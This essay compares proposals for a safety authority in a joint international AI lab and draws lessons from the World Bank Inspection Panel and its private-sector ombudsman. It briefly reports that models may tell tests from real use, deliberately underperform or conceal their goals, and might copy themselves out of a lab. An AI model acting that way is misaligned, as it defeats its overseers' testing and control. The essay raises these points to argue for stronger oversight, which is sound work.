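# Insulating an international AI lab's safety authority from member states and from management

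## Who decides on safety in a joint AI lab

A joint AI lab is an organisation that several states found and fund to develop frontier AI together. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such lab exists. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed many versions since 2023, often with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as a precedent, but they disagree about who should belong. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the two rivals should back a single lab. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership of other countries that have researchers and computing power but could hardly sustain a frontier programme on their own. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes starting with the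 United States and eight allied countries and inviting others, including China, to buy in. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

The main attractions of a joint AI lab are that its members share the cost and gain some control over a technology that one country might otherwise control alone. Forethought adds that a lab well ahead of everyone else could pause for a few months when something looks dangerous. For that to happen, some person or body must have the authority to order the pause and be hard to pressure.

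### One release decision

In a hypothetical case, twelve countries own a lab that has finished training a new model. The lab's director-general has promised the member countries a release in March. A testing unit spends three weeks with the model and finds that it can help a moderately skilled attacker break into a hospital's computer network, and that one simple trick defeats the safeguards against this. A fix would take about four months. The testers conclude that the lab should not release the model yet.

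The testers are the lab's safety authority, the body that judges whether the lab may go ahead with a training run, use a new model internally, or release one. The director-general belongs to management, which means the chief executive, under whatever title, and the staff who must deliver the organisation's results. The twelve governments vote in a council. One of them is also the host state, the country where the lab operates, and its regulators may have a say in what happens there.

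The lab's statutes determine who has the final say when its safety testers object to releasing a model. If the director-general may release it anyway, the testers' finding is only advice. If the council may overturn the finding, it stands until enough member states vote against it. If neither may set it aside, the testers' decision is final. This power to override findings is the most visible means of influence over a safety authority.

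There are also quieter ways to control a safety authority. Whoever appoints the head of the testing unit can pick someone with a relaxed view of cyber risk. Someone can also dismiss the head or let the contract run out. Whoever sets the budget decides how much the testers can spend on salaries and on scarce computing time. Whoever controls access to information decides whether the testers get the model in January or in the last week of February, and whether they see the training records or only the model's answers. Appointment, dismissal, budget, access to information and final say are the five levers over a safety authority, and a reader of any lab's statutes can ask who holds each one.

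Inspectors' access probably matters more for AI than for most other things they inspect. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to evidence that models can tell a test from real use, and warns that they may deliberately underperform or conceal their goals. Testers who see only a model's answers could therefore miss a danger even when management has hidden nothing.

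Capture means that a body's decisions regularly serve those it should check, or one of its overseers, instead of its mandate. The definition requires a pattern because a single lenient or harsh finding may be an honest mistake. Capture can happen without anyone giving an order, since a head of testing whose contract is up for renewal can guess which findings the renewing party would like. A captured authority can also be strict. If its testers hold up every model that would compete with the largest member's national champion, that member has captured them.

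So the testers can make two kinds of error: a wrongful approval, which lets an unsafe step go ahead, and a wrongful block, which stops or delays a step that is safe enough. In the invented case, a March release is a wrongful approval if the hospital attack works outside the test room, and the four-month delay is a wrongful block if the trick needs equipment no real attacker has. A wrongful approval is easier to see afterwards because it can cause visible damage, whereas after a wrongful block nobody learns what the model would have done.

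### What each side may want

Management mostly wants to meet its schedule. It has promised results to the council, its researchers want to see their work used, and a competitor may be a few months behind. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, the incentives inside an AGI project will favour people whose risk assessments are less cautious. She argues this from how organisations work and offers no measurements, but it fits what proponents ask of management. Abecassis and colleagues want rapid decisions and a structure that combines "member state oversight with operational autonomy for appointed leadership". They name no separate safety body. Leaders with that brief have good reason to see four months of repair work as their own failure.

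Member states are harder to predict because their interests differ. One government may press for approval because its armed forces or its industry want the new capability. Another may press for a block because a company at home sells a rival model, or because its national programme needs time to catch up. Either can present its case as a safety argument. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that countries with a strong hold on programme funding might favour projects that benefit their domestic industries over the lab's mission. The same government can also change sides from one model to the next, so it is difficult to say in general whether a council will be too strict or too lax.

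The opposed interests of a council's twelve members might sometimes cancel out, so that the council decides roughly as an honest judge would. This fails under common pressure, an event or interest that pushes several overseers towards the same decision at the same time. If a rival bloc announces a stronger model in February, the director-general and most of the twelve governments will want the March release to go ahead, and the testers will have little support from management or the council.

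The usual solution is a mixed design, which divides the powers over safety among the council, management and outsiders so that none of them holds them all. Before judging mixed designs, it helps to know who would hold these powers in existing proposals. Other international bodies have tried answering to member states, to management and to outsiders, but writing on AI labs tends to cover the safety decision in a few lines while discussing money, chips and secrecy at length.

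### A standard without a judge

An early proposal had a very strict safety rule and nobody to apply it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory countries would forbid any training run above a set amount of computation everywhere else, and would have cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. (The suggested threshold was 10^24 arithmetic operations, a sensible figure for the models of 2023.)

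Researchers inside the facility would first try to build a provably safe model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system at the time. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would accept or reject the proof. They briefly mention a monitoring agency that would ensure the lab follows the best safety techniques, and they want verification that the lab's outputs pose no safety risk before release. But they do not describe a board, a vote or a rule about who appoints the verifiers. Their paper is short and focuses on the worldwide ban, and they explicitly leave aside political feasibility and detailed enforcement rules.

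The gap matters more in a monopoly, though. Exclusivity removes one reason for haste, since no competitor may lawfully catch up, but it makes both kinds of error more harmful. If work is wrongly approved, there is no equally skilled second lab that might have spotted the problem, and if it is wrongly blocked, it stops everywhere because nobody else may do it.

### A weighted vote of the member states

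Forethought's proposal gives decisions on safety to the governments, and is detailed enough for a reader to work through the arithmetic. It is modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a shared system of communications satellites, and includes a plain-English draft treaty. The note is presented as work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so the flaws discussed below are those of a preliminary proposal.

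Members would vote in proportion to their equity in the project. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Those eight are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the semiconductor supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The remaining 23% would be offered for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

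Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the weighted votes. Under the draft treaty, these include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it), and what constraints to put on the values developers train into it.

Suppose first that all the equity votes. Major decisions, including releases, need 66⅔ of the 100 points. The United States has 52, so it can block any major decision by itself, but it needs another 14⅔ to approve a release. The other eight founders have 15 between them. If the United States relied on them alone, a single defector with more than a third of a point would defeat the proposal. It could also seek votes from the later members. A coalition that wanted to stop a release the United States supported would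 need more than 33⅓ points. Even if all eight of the other founders agreed, they would need more than 18 further points from the later members and the countries in good standing.

But companies and individuals may own shares without having a vote. If *n* points of equity carry no vote, and the lab counts only voting equity, the American share of the votes is 52 / (100 − *n*), which reaches two-thirds when *n* is 22.

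| Points of equity without a vote | United States alone | United States and the other eight founders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| 10 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| 22 | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| 23 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| 33 | 77.6% | 100.0% |

If private investors bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States could approve any deployment alone. It might have that power from the lab's first day. The 23 points go on sale in stages, so all of them could still be unsold then, and if unsold equity also carries no vote, the American share of the vote would start at 67.5%. The last row of the table shows the case in which the 10 points for countries in good standing carry no vote either. The draft is unclear about whether those points carry votes. It ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over the lab's decisions as a benefit of membership, and some of the countries in good standing would be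 non-members.

This looks like an oversight. Forethought says it wants other countries to meaningfully constrain the United States on the most important decisions, and its summary gives the American share as 52% of votes, without qualification. One added line could fix this by counting votes as a share of all equity, not only the equity that votes. But every share that doesn't vote would then count as a vote against, making major decisions of all kinds harder to pass.

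The note's main text also requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision, a safeguard that the draft treaty omits. The United States would need the support of at least five other founders however much equity it held, and any four founders could stop a release. This makes the American two-thirds much less of a worry, because without the clause nothing in the voting rules restrains the United States once enough equity goes unvoted. The clause also gives small shareholders much more power. If the other eight founders split their 15% of the equity evenly, four of them could block a decision with 7.5%. That would help guard against wrongful approvals, but four governments might also use it to protect their own companies.

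The main text also proposes two physical safeguards. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, the lab would also encrypt the model weights and distribute them in parts, so that decrypting them would take two-thirds of the founding members acting together. Forethought intends both safeguards to protect against an American takeover of the project. The encryption would also have the same effect as the missing clause, since nobody can deploy a model without its weights. The draft treaty omits both safeguards too.

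Training runs are not on the list of major decisions, so starting one would seem to take only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. The draft does require a responsible scaling policy, a document that ties further development to safety conditions, and a two-thirds majority has to agree on it. A good policy could forbid a run. But the draft again does not specify who would decide whether a model had met the conditions, and "enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements" is itself a major decision. If that phrase covers the scaling policy, development could continue without a vote unless two-thirds of the votes backed enforcing a stop.

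The draft does not create a separate safety authority. It defines a safe model as one that has undergone extensive testing, but does not specify who would test it. Its only expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether the lab has reached AGI, because reaching AGI starts the five-year limit for replacing the interim treaty with a permanent one. The companies that the lab hires to build the models would presumably also test them, and the governments would vote on what the companies reported.

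When member states vote without a safety finding before them, no government has to contradict one. A state can vote yes because it wants the capability, or no because it wants to protect an industry, and outsiders cannot distinguish its vote from one based on the evidence.

### Experts advise and states decide

The Centre for Future Generations' proposal includes experts but leaves the decision on safety to governments. The lab would belong to European countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Its council, called the Member Representative Board, would have one political representative from each country. A supermajority of the board must approve each country's nominee. Votes may depend partly on investment, and major decisions require a weighted supermajority.

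Two boards of independent experts report to this council. The Mission Alignment Board looks after the lab's long-term purpose and carries out internal audits that management cannot influence. The Scaling and Deployment Board comes closest to a safety authority. Its members are specialists outside the Executive Director's authority. They recommend whether to scale up a programme or share a model more widely, draw up the lab's Safety and Security Framework with management, and audit the lab's compliance with it. The council appoints the first members of both boards and approves the framework and significant decisions on scaling and dissemination. The experts provide guidance, but "ultimate control would remain with member countries", according to the summary.

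The blueprint argues for political control on the grounds that AI is already a geopolitical matter and governments will try to steer the lab whatever its statutes provide. It holds that a board of seemingly neutral scientists would only hide this influence, which is better exercised openly. Open control by governments does make it clear who is to blame for a decision to release, but it does not stop the kind of interference that the blueprint itself deplores in the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council. As protection, the blueprint offers a division of labour copied from the European Space Agency, in which governments keep to high-level strategy and leave daily operations to the Executive Director. But a frontier release is a matter of high-level strategy, so this division would not protect the safety finding from governments.

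The Scaling and Deployment Board is more independent of management than of member states, with two weaknesses. It shares responsibility for daily compliance with the Director of Security, whom the Executive Director can appoint and dismiss. It also audits a framework that it wrote jointly with management.

The council approves scaling and dissemination decisions "proposed" by the expert Scaling and Deployment Board. The blueprint leaves unclear whether a decision can reach the council without such a proposal. If it can't, the experts can stop a release by not proposing it, which gives them far more power than "advisory" suggests. If management can go to the council directly, the experts can only advise. A treaty would have to specify which rule applies.

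### A board with binding powers

Hastings-Woodhouse goes furthest towards letting experts decide. In her design, an act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority over a project that takes over AGI development from private companies. The project belongs to the US government alone, so the design must be adapted for a lab with many owners.

The technical team needs the board's approval at several checkpoints in a model's life: before the main training phase, before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and each time somebody wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint the team presents a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe for a particular use, and the work continues only if a supermajority of the board votes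 for it. She does not list public release as a checkpoint, reasoning that a powerful model can do great harm before then, for example if it copies itself out of the lab or thieves steal it. The joint lab would need to add a checkpoint for release, because that is likely to be what its members fight over.

The team must make the case for proceeding. If it can't, the work stops, even if the only reason is that nobody yet knows how to make such a case. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this is quite likely for very advanced models and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The voting rule also favours stopping. She doesn't specify the board's size or the exact supermajority, but with five members and a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes. That would make it harder to push through an unsafe model, but it would also let two members block a safe one.

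Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run at once. Longer pauses would need the consent of increasingly senior people, and only the board could make the final decision on whether to resume. The President could also order an immediate halt, so political leaders could stop a run but could not make one proceed without the board's approval. This is sensible when a single government is in charge and the main fear is that a run will be wrongly approved. But if each of twelve member states had the President's power, any of them could stop the lab for reasons of its own.

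The proposed board would also have the same access to data centres, information and personnel as the contractors on site, and could impose reporting duties on the technical teams. Its appointments would follow the model of two American nuclear bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The President names the Safety Board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Commission fills its seats in much the same way. The Safety Board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer and may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the proposed board to have binding powers like the Commission's.

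She thinks disagreement about who counts as an expert makes appointments difficult, much more so than for nuclear regulators. In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had never heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how seriously respondents took the danger. Whoever draws up the list of candidates can therefore bias the board's findings years in advance, without ever speaking to a member. A council that appointed mainly general machine-learning researchers would probably get a more permissive board than one that appointed mainly AI safety specialists, and it could defend either group as experts.

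The board is supposed to keep to technical safety and leave strategy to politicians, but Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two can't be cleanly separated, since worry about a foreign competitor can change how much risk people tolerate without their noticing. As part of her answer, she proposes a risk-monitoring team whose only job is to estimate the probability of each kind of disaster at every checkpoint, while the board sets the acceptable level of risk and decides. Estimating how likely a model is to cause a disaster is a job for experts, but choosing how much of that risk to accept is partly a value judgement, and member states have a real claim to be heard on it because their citizens bear the risk. A joint lab could let the council fix the tolerable level in advance and leave the safety authority to judge whether a given model meets it. The council would then have its say before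 anyone knew which model, or whose interests, the rule would affect.

In the American setting, a legislature creates the board and confirms its members while the executive runs the project, so the two branches check each other to some extent. A joint lab has no legislature to provide this check, so its council would both own the project and appoint the board members who judge it, unless the founding treaty gave part of that power to somebody else.

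In the table, "not set" means that the proposal's description of its safety arrangements doesn't assign that power to anyone. None of the four descriptions assigns control over dismissal or the budget, although a budget cut could affect a safety authority that depends on annual funding for computing time sooner than a vote would.

| Proposal | Appointment | Dismissal | Budget | Access to information | Final say |
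|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set; building stops without proof of safety |
| Forethought | No safety authority | No safety authority | No safety authority | No safety authority | Council, by two-thirds of weighted votes for deployment |
| Centre for Future Generations | Council | Not set | Not set | Expert board, through its audits | Council |
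| Hastings-Woodhouse | President, with Senate confirmation | Not set | Not set | Expert board, by law | Expert board; the President can order a halt |

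## The World Bank Inspection Panel, a watchdog that answers to member states

The World Bank lends money to governments for development projects such as roads, dams and power stations. It belongs to its member countries, and a Board of Executive Directors approves loans on their behalf. In 2014 the Board had 25 country representatives as well as the president, who usually did not vote, according to 100Reporters' *Dismayed, World Bank Board Rejects Response to ‘Death Squad’ Audit* (2014). The largest shareholders each have their own director, other countries form groups that share one, and votes are roughly proportional to shareholdings. The president runs the staff who design projects, negotiate with borrowers and bring loans to the Board. The Board corresponds to the council of a joint AI lab, and the president and staff correspond to its management.

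Countries that borrow from the Bank sit on the Board beside the rich countries that supply most of its money. When the Board discusses a complaint about a power station in India, India's director is in the room.

The Inspection Panel's three members investigate such complaints. The Panel has less power than a joint lab's safety authority would need, since it judges only whether the Bank followed its own policies and cannot stop a loan. But its founders faced the same problem of protecting expert judgement from people who might not welcome it. They protected it well from management but left the member states in charge.

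### The approval culture

In the mid-1980s the Bank financed the Sardar Sarovar dam and canals on India's Narmada river, which meant moving more than 120,000 people. Protests grew, and in 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, ordered an independent review under Bradford Morse, a retired head of the UN Development Programme. Morse's commission reported a year later that the Bank had broken its own rules, for example by going ahead without a required environmental assessment (World Bank Inspection Panel, 2018, *The Inspection Panel at 25*).

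Conable's successor, Lewis Preston, then set up a task force led by Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice-president, to examine the Bank's operations more widely. It found an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for pushing through as many projects as possible, with too little thought for whether the Bank could carry them out or whom they might hurt. Hastings-Woodhouse predicts much the same incentive inside an AGI project.

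Member states also put pressure on the Bank. In the US Congress, a subcommittee chaired by Barney Frank threatened to cut off American money for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries unless the Bank made reforms, including creating some kind of accountability body. The directors agreed by July 1993 that they needed one, though some feared it would interfere with the Board's role. One director persuaded the others to drop "independent" from the new body's formal title. The Board adopted the founding resolution on 22 September 1993.

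### Protection from management

The resolution gives the Panel three members of different nationalities. The president nominates them after consulting the directors, and the Board appoints them. Former Bank staff, directors and directors' advisers must wait two years before joining the Panel. Members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have no reason to soften a report in hope of reappointment or a job there. Only the Board can remove them, and only for cause. They may question any staff with relevant information and read all relevant records.

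These rules leave management little influence beyond the nomination, though the resolution also let the president choose the Panel's executive secretary. Management tested these limits early on. According to the Panel's history, someone proposed turning the Panel's staff into the secretariat of a Board committee, so that the executive secretary would no longer report to the Panel. Ernst-Günther Bröder, the first chairman, immediately offered to resign, and the proposal went no further.

 

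The resolution gives the Panel much less protection from governments. It does not bar members from working for a member government before or after their term. It provides for a sufficient budget but does not specify who decides what is sufficient. The Panel also needs the borrowing country's consent to inspect anything on its territory.

The Board has the final say on whether the Panel investigates a complaint and on what to do about the findings. Management has 21 days to answer a complaint, and the Panel then has another 21 days to recommend for or against an investigation. If the Board approves one, the Panel reports its findings, and management proposes a response within six weeks for the Board to consider. Ta and Graham (2019) note in *Can Quasi-Judicial Bodies at the World Bank Provide Justice in Human Rights* that complainants cannot appeal.

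### Nepal and Brazil

The Panel received its first request in October 1994. It concerned Arun III, a planned dam, power plant and access road in Nepal estimated to cost about $800 million. Management said it had followed every relevant policy and opposed an investigation, but the Panel recommended one and the Board agreed. The Panel found that the environmental assessment was "piecemeal" and that resettlement was poorly supervised, and it questioned the project's economics. James Wolfensohn, who had become president a few months earlier, ordered a separate economic review and withdrew the Bank's support in August 1995.

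This was a favourable case for the Panel. Nepal had little weight on the Board, and Wolfensohn had no record of his own to defend. The project had also met dissent among the staff. Martin Karcher, a division chief in the Bank's South Asia department, had quit over it, according to Down To Earth's *Saving the World Bank*.

Brazil was a much larger borrower. In June 1995 the Panel received a complaint about a project in Rondônia meant to protect the Amazon forest and its inhabitants. The complainants said new roads were speeding up deforestation instead. Management blamed the borrower. The Panel recommended an investigation, but the Board considered the extent of the harm unclear and asked for a further factual review, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Rondonia Natural Resources Management Project*. In that review, the Panel confirmed extensive environmental damage and concluded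 that management's poor supervision had contributed to it.

By then management had offered the Board a plan to fix the problems, and the Board rejected the investigation. It later rejected another, into the Yacyretá dam on the border between Argentina and Paraguay, after management produced last-minute action plans.

The Panel's history does not give the directors' votes in these cases, but it quotes Ibrahim Shihata, the general counsel who had guided the Panel's creation. He wrote in 2000 that borrowing countries had come to oppose investigations whenever they could avoid them, and that every recommendation to investigate divided the Board. He also explained that the action plans worked because directors could hardly ignore a proposed remedy, and a good enough remedy made an investigation seem superfluous.

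A director could vote that way in good faith, since villagers may gain more from a prompt repair than from a long inquiry. But the plan came from the people whose conduct was in question, and it suited the borrower, which avoided an embarrassing investigation. Management and the borrowing states shared this pressure to avoid investigations. The rules on Panel members' terms and later employment could not help, because the members had not given way. They had recommended an investigation, and the Board had refused it.

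### A desk study in Washington

After reviewing the Panel's rules in October 1996, the Board let the Panel make a "preliminary assessment" of the alleged damage before recommending an investigation. The Panel had about eight weeks for this, or longer if the Board agreed, and had to show only that a complaint looked justified on its face. The Board hoped the change would settle some cases early, and it confirmed its own power to authorise investigations. But the longer first stage also gave the directors more evidence to argue over before deciding whether to authorise an investigation, and it gave management more time to prepare a plan.

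In 1993 the World Bank approved a loan to India's National Thermal Power Corporation, partly to expand two coal-fired power stations in the Singrauli region. About 370 families had to move to make room for ash dumps. Residents complained to the Panel on 1 May 1997, and on 24 July it recommended an urgent investigation into their resettlement.

On 2 September, management sent an updated action programme directly to the Board, so the Panel had no chance to assess it. Management had agreed the programme with the Indian government and the power company. The directors could not reach a decision when they met on 9 September. Two days later they compromised by letting the Panel investigate, but only from Washington. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Report on Investigation* (1997) explains that some directors, whom it does not name, had argued that the public would see a field investigation as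 an inquiry into India's conduct. Rediff pointed out that the Board included an Indian director.

Working from Washington, the Panel still found evidence of the approval culture. Senior regional managers had pressed staff to finish the loan before the financial year ended in June 1993. One specialist prepared the resettlement plans during a two-week visit in May. The hurry achieved nothing, because the borrower did not sign until December and the Bank disbursed no money until March 1995.

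The Panel could check the files against conditions in Singrauli only because Bröder had visited during the preliminary assessment. Much of the Bank's own information came from the power company. Without that visit, the Panel would have judged the project largely on the borrower's figures.

### The 1999 bargain

By early 1999 the Panel had handled 15 requests and carried out two investigations. The Board had refused four others that the Panel recommended. On those figures, the Board accepted two of six recommendations, and one of the two it accepted led to the Singrauli desk study. The Board adopted a second set of clarifications on 20 April 1999, after 18 months of negotiation among directors, management, the Panel and campaigners.

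The main change was a promise by the Board to limit itself. If the Panel recommends an investigation, the Board will authorise it "without making a judgment on the merits". The directors may discuss only six technical conditions:

- At least two people with a common interest, living in the borrowing country, have complained.
- They allege a serious breach of Bank policy that has harmed them or is likely to.
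- They say that they took the matter to management and got an inadequate response.
- The complaint is not about procurement.
- The loan is still open and the Bank has not paid out nearly all of it.
- The Panel has not already made a recommendation on the matter, unless there is new evidence.

The Board also barred management from approaching the directors about a request before the Panel has finished investigating, as it had done over Singrauli. Management must now send its first response, including any proposed remedies, to the Panel. It presents its recommendations to the Board after the investigation.

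In return, borrowers got limits on the Panel's work. The Panel must keep a low profile in the country and avoid appearing to investigate the government. It may no longer use an early visit to report on whether the Bank broke its rules, which removed the kind of evidence that had saved the Singrauli study. The Board also said that it should not ask the Panel to monitor action plans, and field visits still needed the borrower's consent.

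Over the following decade the Board approved all 20 of the Panel's recommendations to investigate, up from two of six. That increase is hard to attribute to chance, and the new rule is the obvious explanation. But the Panel may also have become more careful about what it recommended, in which case some of the resistance had only moved to an earlier stage.

One of the first cases under the new rules concerned China's Western Poverty Reduction Project, which would have resettled people from other parts of the country in an area where Tibetans lived. The International Campaign for Tibet, an American organisation, complained on the Tibetans' behalf, and China objected that no local inhabitant had filed the claim. The objection had a basis in the resolution, which lets foreign representatives act only in exceptional cases and with the Board's agreement. The Panel found the request eligible but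 left the Board to decide whether the organisation could represent the Tibetans.

As a compromise, the Board ordered an investigation on its own authority, which it had never done before. The World Bank's *2025 Accountability Resolution* (2025) preserves this power. The Panel found that staff had put the project in too low a category of environmental risk and that local people were afraid to speak freely. Management admitted several failings. China eventually decided to do without the Bank's money, and Wolfensohn strengthened the Bank's environment department. The Board had ordered the investigation against the wishes of a major borrower, but neither the Board nor the Panel had power over a government that was willing to give up the Bank's funding.

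### Arguments over remedies

Even after borrowers could no longer count on stopping investigations, they had reason to care about what followed. When the Board reconsidered the Panel's powers in the late 2010s, the most controversial proposal was to let the Panel check automatically whether management carried out its action plans. Devex's *Fears grow World Bank board could compromise on accountability reforms* reported that borrowing countries, especially India, strongly opposed this. In March 2020 the Board approved a package that included more oversight of action plans, according to Accountability Counsel, a group that supports complainants.

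The reform also added dispute resolution. Under the World Bank (2020) resolution, the complainants and the borrower may try to negotiate a settlement after the Board has authorised an investigation, and the Panel must wait while they do. If they sign an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its rules. This may suit a family that wants compensation more than a ruling, but other people never learn whether management was at fault. In a joint AI lab that would be a serious loss, because a dangerous model could harm people who had no part in the settlement.

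The Board made the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service separate entities in March 2025, according to the Panel's *About the Inspection Panel*. In 2026 the Board made plans to merge both with the Bank Group's private-sector watchdog.

### Does influence on the Board predict investigations?

By September 2017, the Panel had received 120 requests, of which it registered 89 and investigated 34 (Castro de la Mata, El-Bakri and colleagues, *The World Bank Inspection Panel*, 2019). By its 25th anniversary in 2018, it had received 128 requests and opened 36 investigations, including one still in progress (Devex, *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*). *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (Global Issues, 2026) reports 186 complaints by May 2026. The Board still authorises each investigation individually, most recently in March 2026 for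 a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique (World Bank Inspection Panel, *Board Approves Panel Recommendation to Investigate Mozambique*, 2026).

These totals do not show whether powerful countries escape investigation. There is evidence that politics influences the Bank's lending, which is a separate decision from whether to investigate. *Measuring Donor Influence* (2022) cites research finding that temporary members of the UN Security Council receive disproportionately large amounts from the Bank, perhaps in exchange for their votes. Ta and Graham assembled data on all 239 complaints to the Panel and its private-sector counterpart, and *The World Bank as an enforcer of human rights* (Zvobgo and Graham, 2020) examines what makes complaints more likely to succeed. But no published study seems to test whether a borrower's influence on the Board predicts which of its projects the Panel investigates.

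Such a test would be difficult because there were only about six recommendations to compare before 1999, and the Board's refusals might have resulted as much from management's action plans as from the borrower's influence. In the decade after 1999 the Board approved every recommendation, so a researcher could not detect favouritism from its votes and would have to look at which complaints the Panel recommended, or at how fully the Bank repaired the harm. The early cases fit the idea that large borrowers protected themselves, but they are too few to establish it.

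### The case for leaving the Board in charge

The Panel's link to the Board gave it access that an outside critic would have lacked. Its members could demand files and interviews, and their reports went directly to the people who approve the loans, so directors could compare management's account with the Panel's. Gonzalo Castro de la Mata, who chaired the Panel from 2014 to 2018, said in Devex's *Q&A* that "whenever we say something, the building shakes", and that every case he had seen in five years had received a proper response. He was defending his own institution, but he also admitted that complainants sometimes failed to get full redress. Ta and Graham offer some independent support, having found that complaints to the two watchdogs led to compensation and to halted or altered projects.

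Board backing may not fully explain the Panel's survival. Alvaro Umaña, one of its first three members, doubted that it would have survived without Wolfensohn, the Bank's president and head of management. A future president might have been less friendly to it.

Legitimacy is another argument for letting member states decide. A dam can displace one village and bring electricity to many others, and three appointed experts have a weak claim to settle that trade-off for a whole country. On the trek to the Arun site, Umaña met a woman carrying a heavy load of wood who told him she wanted to see a car before she died. An elected government can claim to speak for her as well as for the people who would lose their land, though not every government on the Board is elected. Governments may also correct for excessive caution. Jörg Frieden, a former Swiss director, said that fear of the Panel had made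 staff avoid risk and innovation. In a joint lab, such caution would mean more wrongful blocks.

This argument supports letting governments control the rules and the final trade-off. It gives much less support to letting them prevent an investigation, because they need the facts to make the trade-off well. The 1999 clarifications divide authority in roughly this way. The Board writes the policies and chooses the remedy, but it has promised not to judge a complaint before the Panel has investigated it.

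A joint lab's council could make a similar promise to let its testers examine any model without first debating whether the examination is worthwhile. Promising to accept the result would be harder, and the Bank's directors have never had to give up their power to decide what to do about the Panel's findings. An investigation might embarrass a government, but a blocked release could deny it a capability it has already paid for.

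## The World Bank Group's private-sector watchdog, moved from the president to the board

The International Finance Corporation (IFC) is the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private business. In the 2020 financial year it put $22 billion into companies and financial institutions in developing countries. The executive directors who govern the World Bank also sit on IFC's Board, and the Bank's president is IFC's president too. IFC's clients are mostly companies, which have no seat on the Board, although their governments may.

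The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) has handled complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC) since 1999. It also covers a smaller sister body, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures investors against political risks. CAO can mediate between complainants and a company, or investigate whether IFC followed its own environmental and social policies. It does not rule on the company's conduct, and it cannot stop an investment.

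CAO reported to the president until July 2021 and has reported to the Board since. Watchdogs rarely change overseer while keeping the same job, so CAO's move allows a comparison of the two arrangements inside one institution. The comparison is rough because the complaints before and after 2021 differed and the policy that moved CAO also changed other rules.

### Findings under the president

In those years, CAO sent each finished investigation report to the president with IFC's written response, and it published both once the president had cleared the response. The president, who also headed IFC's management, therefore decided whether IFC had answered well enough.

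In 2008 IFC agreed to lend $450 million towards Tata Mundra, a 4,000-megawatt coal-fired power station on the coast of Gujarat, India. Fishing families complained in 2011 that the plant was harming their catch and cutting them off from the shore. CAO found in 2013 that IFC had paid too little attention to the risks to these families. IFC disputed much of the report, and the president, Jim Yong Kim, cleared its response. Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, law professors who were involved in creating the Inspection Panel, complain in an article carried by Global Issues that IFC ignored a finding on an Indian coal plant, probably this one. The families sued IFC in the United States. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that IFC does not have absolute immunity from lawsuits, though lower courts later dismissed the suit on other grounds.

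The second case concerned Dinant, a palm-oil and food company in Honduras to which IFC had agreed to lend $30 million. Dinant was involved in a violent conflict over land in the Aguán valley. In January 2014, CAO reported that IFC had underestimated the danger, partly because its working culture encouraged staff to overlook or even conceal such risks. This resembles the "approval culture" that had helped bring about the Inspection Panel two decades earlier. IFC's first action plan drew heavy criticism, and it issued a stronger one a few months later.

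Both findings stayed on the record. IFC could dispute them, but the president did not declare CAO wrong. How much IFC did in response seems to have depended partly on how hard outsiders pressed. Management influenced the response to a finding more than the finding itself.

### The move to the Board

Peter Woicke, a former head of IFC, chaired an external review of the system in 2020. The review team found too much friction between CAO and IFC and too little remedy for people whose complaints CAO had upheld. It recommended that CAO report to the Board. The president could hardly oversee CAO neutrally while heading the organisation under investigation, and the Inspection Panel already reported to the Board.

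The new policy took effect on 1 July 2021. IFC (2021) said the policy preserved CAO's independence from management and strengthened the role of the Boards. Janine Ferretti, CAO's head, had steered the reform and welcomed it as a strong, shared commitment to accountability.

Day (2021), in *New CAO Policy Comes Into Effect*, went through the changes for Accountability Counsel. They affected the five levers unevenly:

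- **Appointment.** CAO's director general would answer to the Boards, and the policy laid down a selection process. Civil-society representatives sit on the selection committee, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026).
- **Dismissal and budget.** Day's summary mentions safeguards for the director general's independence but no specific change to either lever. With the president out of the reporting line, pressure through them would more likely come from the directors.
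- **Access to information.** IFC acquired an express duty to support CAO's process and engage with it.
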